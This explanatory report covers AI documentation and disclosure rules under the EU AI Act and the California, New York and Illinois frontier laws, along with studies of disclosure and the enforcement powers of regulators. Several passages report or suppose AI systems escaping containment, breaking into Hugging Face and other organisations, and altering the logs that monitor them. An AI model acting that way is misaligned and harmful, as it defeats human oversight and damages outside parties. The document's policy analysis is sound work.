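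The developer must complete this file before sale and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, smaller companies can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". The outside bodies that assess products must accept the simplified form. A company whose AI is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, prepares a single file for both the AI rules and the product rules.

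A vendor can only document what it knows, so gaps in the model company's information are likely to reappear in the vendor's file. A national authority investigating the triage tool can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to request the missing information from the model company.

Large frontier developers must send American state agencies summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public does not receive these summaries, and New York and Illinois exempt them from state freedom of information laws. They are the only documents described here that are specifically about models a company may not yet have released.

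### The EU's form and the code behind it

The EU has combined the two lists for general-purpose models into a Model Documentation Form. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model, or some combination of these. The form is in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's other two chapters cover copyright and, only for models with systemic risk, safety and security.

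Signatories don't have to use the form, but they must record everything it covers. They make the entries meant for customers available to them and keep the rest for the AI Office to request. The AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose and can request only the entries it strictly needs. Signatories also promise to answer customers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. They promise to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

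The form has no entry for test results, although Article 53 requires the regulators' file to include the model's evaluation results. The safety and security chapter covers these results for models with systemic risk, but the developer of a less advanced model could complete every entry in the form without stating how well the model performs.

Most of the companies with the most advanced models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

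Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate but does not change a company's duties under the Act. A signatory can point to the code, although following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, while a company that does not sign, such as Meta, has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take commitments in the code into account when it sets a fine. Future European technical standards would protect companies more strongly, because the Commission would have to presume that a company following them complies with the duties they cover.

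The Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, a year after their duties began. It says it will usually start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and a company discuss problems before any formal action.

The table compares the main documents that these laws require.

| Document | Who writes it | What goes in | Who reads it | When to update | Maximum fine for falsehood |
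|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Developers of general-purpose models | Main sources and rough size of training content; removal of illegal content | Public | The Act sets no interval | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Frontier AI framework (California, New York, Illinois) | Large frontier developers | How the company manages catastrophic risk | Public | Yearly review; publish major changes within 30 days | $1 million; in New York and Illinois, $3 million for later violations |
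| Transparency report (same states) | Frontier developers | Uses and restrictions; large developers add risk summaries | Public | With each new or substantially modified model | As above, for large developers only |
| EU Annex XII information | Developers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exemption | Capabilities, limits and how to integrate the model | Companies building on the model | Keep up to date | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
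| EU Annex XI file | Same as Annex XII | Training, data, computation and energy; tests for systemic-risk models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Keep up to date | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Annex IV file | Developers of high-risk systems | Design, data, tests, oversight and monitoring | National authorities and outside assessors | Complete before sale, then keep up to date | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

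The EU percentages apply when they exceed the fixed amounts, so the difference between EU and American state fines grows with the size of the company. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum EU fine for misleading the Commission about a model would be €300 million, while New York could seek $1 million for a first violation. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a developer is liable for both negligent and deliberate errors, and for incomplete as well as false information.

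Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the lower figure for high-risk systems, which is the penalty for misleading the authorities or outside assessors. A false file may also breach the duty to document the system properly, which carries a higher maximum penalty.

All three American laws forbid frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. However, New York's and Illinois's acts provide fines only for large developers that make such statements.

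### An invented model, entry by entry

Suppose a company called Larkfield AI releases a model named Heron in March 2027. Larkfield has signed the EU code, and its revenue in 2026 was $2 billion. Heron has 600 billion parameters, and Larkfield used 1.4 × 10^26 operations to train it. Heron is above the compute thresholds in the EU and the three states, and Larkfield is a large frontier developer.

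The table shows some of the entries Larkfield would complete under the EU and state rules. "No" means the company has no specific duty to share the information with that group, though it may choose to.

| Entry | Larkfield's answer | Public | Customers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 1 March 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Writing, programming and data analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
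| Types of training data | Web pages, licensed books, users' chats, synthetic data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapons tests | Gave novices little help | Summary | Public summary | Detailed results, for the AI Office |
| Maximum input | 1 million tokens | No | Yes | AI Office only |
| Parameters | 600 billion | No | "500 billion to 1 trillion" | Exact for the AI Office, range for national authorities |
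| Data cleaning | Removed duplicates and advertisements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or biased data | Filtered known abuse images; compared coverage of dialects | General description of the illegal-content checks only | Public summary | Yes |
| Training tokens | 3.2 × 10^13 | Broad range | Public summary | 3.2 × 10^13 for the AI Office, 3 × 10^13 for national authorities |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10^26 | No | No | 1.4 × 10^26 for the AI Office, 10^26 for national authorities |
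| Energy for training | 97,000 megawatt-hours | No | No | Yes |
| Risk from internal use | Model could alter the logs that monitor it | No | No | Summary for state agencies |

The form gives national authorities rounder numbers than the AI Office, which limits the damage if one of many authorities leaks them. But rounding also makes the answers harder to check. If every parameter is active for each token, the AI Office can estimate the compute for pretraining from the other entries:

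6 × (6 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.15 × 10^26

This leaves about 0.25 × 10^26 for later training, which Larkfield should be able to explain. A national authority that knows only the parameter range and the rounded number of tokens would get an estimate anywhere from 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^26, so it could miss a substantial misstatement.

The public has no right to see the compute figure, even though compute determines whether Larkfield has most of these duties. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with them, but outsiders will still lack the main fact they would need to identify a company that should have filed and didn't.

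### What developers may withhold

Trade secrets and security, the usual grounds for secrecy, both apply here. A rival that knew the exact mix of Heron's training data could copy the mix without paying for the experiments that produced it. A detailed description of how Larkfield protects the model's weights (its parameters) would help someone trying to steal them. Even safety test results can be sensitive, because a list of the weapons questions Heron answered correctly would show an attacker what to ask.

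The EU protects trade secrets mainly by limiting who sees the information. Article 53 lets developers withhold them from customers but not from the regulators' file. Officials must keep the file's contents confidential and store them securely. Larkfield could therefore cite trade secrets to withhold its exact data mix from a customer, but not to refuse a valid request from the AI Office.

The American laws rely more on published documents, so they need rules on redaction. A developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. Larkfield, for example, might write that it deleted two paragraphs on how it detects intruders because they would help someone avoid detection. The developer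 must also keep the original for five years.

The developer decides what to redact, and none of the three laws requires a state official to approve the decision in advance. In Illinois, outside auditors will be able to read the unredacted versions from 2028. Readers elsewhere have to judge from the developer's explanation whether the redaction was necessary.

Summaries may hide more than redactions do. The state laws require only a summary of each risk assessment. A developer that leaves a worrying result out of the summary has not redacted anything, so it has no duty to mention the omission unless it makes the summary materially misleading. New York could address this without a new statute, because its act lets the new AI office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional publication requirements. The state could, for example, require developers to list every test they ran,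 even if the details of some have to stay secret.

### Models that other people have changed

Documentation describes a model as its developer released it. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it and pass on a version that behaves differently, such as one that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The original system card would then give false reassurance about the new version, even if it accurately described the original.

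Under the EU rules, a company that changes a model enough can become the legal developer of the modified version. The code limits the company's documentation to the changes it made, and the form has an entry for the original model's name, so a reader can consult both files if both exist. Open-source developers are exempt from Annexes XI and XII if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, unless the model has systemic risk.

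The Commission's 2025 guidelines use one third of the original training compute as a rough test of whether someone who modifies a model becomes its developer. If Larkfield published Heron's weights, someone modifying the model would have to use about 4.7 × 10^25 operations to reach this threshold. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so the modified version could be much more dangerous than the original without anyone having a duty to document the difference.

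New York's definition of a frontier developer has a similar gap because it covers only people who have used, or intend to use, frontier-level compute themselves. The original developer remains covered but may know nothing about the new version. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor accepted that developers may describe the limits of their knowledge when they report an incident with such a model. The amended act also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

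This is fair to developers, who cannot track every copy of a model they have given away. But before release, they can retrain a copy themselves to test how easily others could remove its safeguards. None of the three state laws specifically requires this experiment. The results would be among the most useful things a transparency report on an open-weight model could contain, because the developer cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them.

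## Whether documentation is complete, accurate and used

Model cards and system cards were voluntary for years, so researchers could measure how much companies disclose when they have a choice. Studies of what the new laws have changed are only beginning to appear.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the best-known measurement, scored ten developers of the leading general-purpose models, often called foundation models. Each developer received one point for every indicator it met out of 100, such as disclosing its model's size. Of these indicators, 32 concerned the data, labour and computation used to build a model, 33 the model itself, and 35 its distribution and use. Companies could contest their scores before publication.

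| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own searches for six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. The researchers asked companies to write reports, and companies used them to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

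The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the indicators, often to ask for more specific information, and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek that scored badly. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, but it had sent in a report in 2024 and did not in 2025. The averages therefore don't show that the industry became a third more secretive. Some companies did disclose less, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it sent in a report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

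Comparisons within a single year are more reliable. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a commercial company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although IBM has less to lose than a company whose frontier model is its main product. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

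Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Training on test questions inflates a model's score, and readers of a system card can't correct for this.

The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a developer could get a full score for a dangerous model by describing it honestly.

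### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most AI models come from much smaller developers, many of whom share their work on the website Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 (43%) had a model card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The cards were often thin. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the standard sections each card contained.

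| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers explained how they had built a model much more often than how well it worked. The researchers' software found performance figures in only 27% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though it may have missed some. The reported results tended to be overall averages, without the separate figures for different groups of people that Mitchell and colleagues had made central to the original model card.

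Documentation may have improved since 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, but more than 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model produces a given output. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022.

### Missing documents

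The EU's public summary of training content is the clearest case of a required document that companies failed to publish. Companies have had to publish it for new models since August 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models by then.

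Not every missing summary was a breach, because providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish one. The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the count mainly shows how little companies publish when they face no fines. The count would be worth repeating now that fines are possible.

Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai have not published safety frameworks either, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

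A document can also be missing because the law does not require it. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, but California's emergency services office concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Mission Local report adds that the public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators the company had let in. Those investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI acted properly on what it knew.

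The Institute for Law & AI explains why the law did not clearly apply. Three of SB 53's four categories of incident did not fit. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company may not meet all these conditions. Legislators had wanted reports to warn the state before a disaster, but this definition excludes some of the most useful warnings.

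### Vague documents

California's law on training data, which took effect in January 2026, produced the opposite result from the EU's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted disclosures, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes how little some of them conveyed. OpenAI's short statement includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising tools to YouTube to Gemini, and acknowledged in it that its training data may include copyrighted work. A novelist who wants to know whether either company trained on her books would learn almost nothing from these statements.

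Safety frameworks are longer but have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Companies often used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps such as pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

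AI companies can't yet be expected to match the standards of aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from, so it is fairer to compare them with their competitors. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The study scored what companies promised, and what they do may be better or worse.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller versions of their frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Its seven expert reviewers graded nine companies on information sharing, from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades are a rough guide to disclosure, because the category also counts political positions, such as whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

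### Documents that no longer say what readers think

Specific documentation can still mislead, as Epic's sepsis figures could when applied to a new hospital. Safety frameworks can also mislead because companies rewrite them.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own account of the revision. Suppose a company used to test its models every four months and now promises to test every six. If the company gives the new interval in its changelog, the change is announced. If it writes only that it "updated its testing schedule", the change is partially announced. If it does not mention testing, the change is silent.

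Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that companies published with some account of the changes. The companies fully announced 36% of them, partially announced 34% and omitted 30%. xAI published no account of its four revisions, which contained another 88 material changes.

Across all the companies, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the weaker commitments, compared with 52% of the stronger ones. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally referred to a model "substantially accelerating" AI research from its 2020–2024 pace, with a doubling as the example. The new version dropped both the example and the dates. The announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels, which may have been true of other levels but was misleading about this one.

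The exact percentages are uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the classification, including for Anthropic's own framework, and Zhu was the only human reviewer. The models' labels often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The share of changes that companies failed to announce clearly also falls from 64% to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of individual commitments. The finding about the direction of the changes is more reliable, since it held in seven of the eight revisions.

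SB 53 has not visibly led companies to announce changes more clearly. They failed to clearly announce 60% of changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but there was little reason to expect an improvement, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a revision but doesn't require it to list the changes. Zhu proposes requiring that list. This would take little work, since any word processor can produce a marked-up copy. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, though not for the largest.

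### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's framework. The Midas Project said the framework required special safeguards for such a model, against dangers such as deception and sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

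OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the framework requires those safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relies on indirect ones. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

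The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what its framework had promised. OpenAI explained how it interpreted the framework in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders had no chance to object before release. If a developer can decide what an unclear promise means when it releases a model, the promise does not restrain it much. The remaining factual question is whether the model had long-range autonomy, which outsiders can't judge well without seeing OpenAI's tests.

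### Does anyone act on disclosure?

Governments have used disclosure to change companies' behaviour in many other fields. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of how people make decisions, and when companies notice those decisions and respond. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, must display a hygiene grade where customers can see it. A diner who sees a C can easily eat somewhere else, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

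For documentation to make a company improve through customer pressure, readers must care about the information, understand it, receive it before they decide, and have an alternative. The company must then be able to tell why it is losing customers, and find that improving costs less than losing them.

Model cards on Hugging Face come closest to meeting these conditions, because the card is on the page where people download the model. Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards increased downloads. A Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared the models' weekly downloads over the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 48%. In the other batch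 of 26, they rose by 2.2%, almost the same as in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because they added the other batch only a week later and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that documentation attracts users. It also could not show whether people chose more suitable models or used them more carefully, which matters more than how often they clicked.

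Business customers may have more influence than individual users over what developers disclose. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Individual chatbot users seldom ask about training data, but a bank buying a model has lawyers who do, and it can refuse to sign the contract. The pattern fits this explanation, but it involves only a few companies, which differ in other ways too.

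Frontier AI frameworks fail the conditions almost completely. Few people will choose a chatbot by comparing companies' plans for preventing biological attacks. Even if they did, most of the people such an attack would harm are not the company's customers, so they cannot put pressure on it by refusing to buy. Pressure has to come from others, such as regulators, journalists, investors and the company's own staff.

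There is some evidence that these readers use disclosures. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published its framework and its risk classification. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first transparency index when writing the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Companies also published new information when the index team asked them for reports. Some of this improvement in disclosure did not last, and none of these studies measured whether disclosure made a model safer.

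### Box-ticking and the cost of candour

Critics of mandatory documentation worry that companies will fill in forms without changing anything. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way of reporting AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing. A model card can be complete and still describe a badly designed test. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly says that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intentions".

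Routine form-filling can still be useful. Automatic tools had used a template to write 85% of the environmental impact sections in Hugging Face model cards. Developers did not have to think about the climate to produce these sections, but the tools track carbon emissions, so readers got information that most cards lack. A measurement is informative even when the form is filled in without much thought, but a description of a company's "approach" usually is not.

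Another objection is that disclosure punishes honest companies. A developer that lists its data sources makes it easier for copyright holders to sue, and such lawsuits can be expensive. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one in 2025. When members of Congress proposed in March 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the bill seemed designed to create "further avenues for litigation". Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) also quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill and expects disclosure to start a "race to the top" on safety.

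The objection is strongest against voluntary disclosure, where a candid company takes a risk that its rivals avoid. A duty that applies to everyone removes much of this disadvantage, but only if it is specific. Under a loose duty, a company that names its data sources still invites lawsuits, while its rivals can comply by posting two general sentences. Some of those lawsuits may be justified. If a company used books unlawfully, the people who wrote them have a stronger claim to that information than the company has to secrecy.

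Supporters of mandatory documents reply that even an uninformative one puts a company's account on record. A company that says nothing about its tests is hard to accuse of lying, but if it states that a model failed to help novices make a weapon, a regulator who later obtains contrary results can seek a fine for a false statement. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, and partly because transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments.

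The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows that this argument works only if the document is clear enough for evidence to contradict it and someone can get that evidence. California's law is weak on access to evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The EU's AI Office can at least request a developer's technical file directly.

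## Public bodies that oversee AI

Journalists and watchdog groups can point out that a developer's documents look wrong, but usually only a public body can make the developer hand over the evidence. Governments have given these bodies very different powers. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model's weights, and a developer that refuses faces a fine. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models but cannot compel developers to do anything.

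### One agency or many?

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the best-known argument for a single agency, proposes that a US federal agency approve certain algorithms before anyone may sell them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. Tutt argues that courts will struggle with learning algorithms because their behavior is hard to predict or explain, and it is hard to say who is responsible when they cause harm. Medicines once raised a similar problem, since patients could not tell a safe one from a dangerous one. Congress began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe in 1938, a year after an untested medicine killed about 100 Americans.

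Tutt's agency could sort algorithms by how predictable they are, set standards for most of them, and require approval only for the most dangerous. The top category in his scheme is software that can improve itself, which seemed remote in 2017. In October 2026 the EU's scientific advisers held a special meeting on recent AI incidents, and the European Commission lists "recursive self-improvement" among its topics.

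Another reason for a single agency is that few people understand frontier models well enough to question a developer's engineers. If a dozen regulators compete for these experts, each may end up with one or two. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) accordingly limits the idea to the most capable models. It proposes registration, safety standards and a supervisory authority, and discusses licensing developers.

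The comparison between AI and medicines is weakest for approval. A drug trial tests one drug for one disease, and the result holds for later batches, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer may change it a month later. Officials who can veto a product also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

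Sector regulators, by contrast, already know their fields and have inspectors and legal powers. The White House preferred them in early 2026. In its policy framework, it told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC* for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

Existing agencies can also act without a new law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But it's not obvious that a consumer protection law covers an AI model that breaks into another company's computers, so a specialist body has a clear advantage in cases like this.

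In the EU, national authorities will supervise most AI systems, such as the CV-screening tool described earlier, while the AI Office supervises the general-purpose models they are built on.

### What a regulator needs

A government has to decide what an AI oversight body may do, whether it creates a new body or uses an existing one. The table compares five bodies that deal with frontier models.

| Body | Can it demand information? | Can it test models? | Can it fine or stop a release? |
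|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, even if the developer objects | Yes, through the European Commission |
| California's emergency services office | Receives reports the law requires | No | No, the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York's AI office | Receives reports the law requires | No general power | The attorney general can seek fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | With the developer's agreement, or if the model is public | No |
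| CAISI (US) | No | With the developer's agreement, or if the model is public | No |

The power to demand information burdens companies the least and is the most useful, because a regulator needs information to decide whether to use its other powers. Testing lets officials check what companies tell them. Fines punish a company after the fact, and one that earns billions from a model may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. An order to stop a release can prevent harm, but a mistaken order does the most damage, so it makes sense to reserve this power for urgent cases.

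None of these bodies is fully independent of politicians. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Office, is Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, and her job includes promoting Europe's technology industry. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. A body in this position may hesitate to act against a company its government wants to succeed.

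Funding affects independence too. A regulator that relies on an annual budget can lose funding after an unpopular decision. Compulsory fees from developers avoid this. They also give a company less influence than voluntary contributions would, because the company can't withhold them.

Pay is an obstacle to recruitment. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times that. The UK institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what the companies offer.

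The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit is too small to repeat the work of every frontier developer's safety team, but it may have enough people to ask good questions and recognize wrong answers.

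### A case at the AI Office, step by step

Larkfield AI, the invented developer in the earlier example, told state agencies that its Heron model might alter the logs used to monitor it. In a continuation of that example, an employee reports through the AI Office's whistleblower tool in late 2027 that Heron has altered these logs while working for customers, and that Larkfield has told nobody.

The Office would probably start with an information request under Article 91 of the AI Act. It might ask for Larkfield's test results, its records of the altered logs and its reasons for not reporting them. The request must set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. Larkfield would face no immediate penalty for ignoring the first request. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission would then send a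 second request, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of Heron under Article 92. It can also evaluate Heron to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific advisers. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Office may ask for the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it for this evaluation, as well as every level of access that Larkfield's own employees have. It can also make Larkfield switch off any logging that would record what the officials do, so that the company can't see which tests they ran and prepare for them.

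The Office may hire outside experts for the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or money with the developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically exclude experts with such ties, and an automatic ban would probably be impractical because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that develop them or under contract to them. Larkfield can object to an expert it thinks is biased.

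If the evaluation confirms that Heron alters its logs, the Commission can use Article 93 to require Larkfield to comply with its legal duties or reduce the risk, for example by storing the logs where Heron can't reach them. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it, though a recall would achieve much less if Larkfield had published Heron's weights. If Larkfield offers a satisfactory remedy first, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action.

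The last step is a fine under Article 101. To impose one, the Commission opens formal proceedings and sends Larkfield its preliminary findings. Larkfield then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can see the evidence against it, although only its outside lawyers and experts may read most confidential documents in full. Larkfield has an annual turnover of $2 billion, so the maximum fine would be $60 million. The company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court can also increase it.

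The Commission can act without completing every step. It can fine a company for refusing access to a model without proving that the model is dangerous. In an urgent case, it can block a model from the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach of the Act. The power to block a model early matters because the full procedure could be slow. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), and a model may be obsolete long before then.

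### The first four months

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the Office had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties.

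Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's requests for information covered how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, whether they act on outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. It sent no request to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

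The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This was a sensible place to start, because few companies had published a summary by January 2026 and a missing document is much easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment.

In October the Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Both companies had disclosed over the summer that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and both had voluntarily given the Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office later asked how many incidents there had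 been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Office was therefore still at the first of its four steps in both cases.

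Four months is short for an investigation of this kind, but critics want the Office to go further. In November several European organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, published an open letter about AI safety. Uuk reports that they asked the Office to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

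### The Hugging Face incident

The Office's most serious test so far began before it had any of these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

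It is unclear how much the Office learned before the public did. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Office without undue delay, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face intrusion under the Act. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, wrote that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notification came no earlier than the post, and in either case the Office learned of the incident from the company that had caused it.

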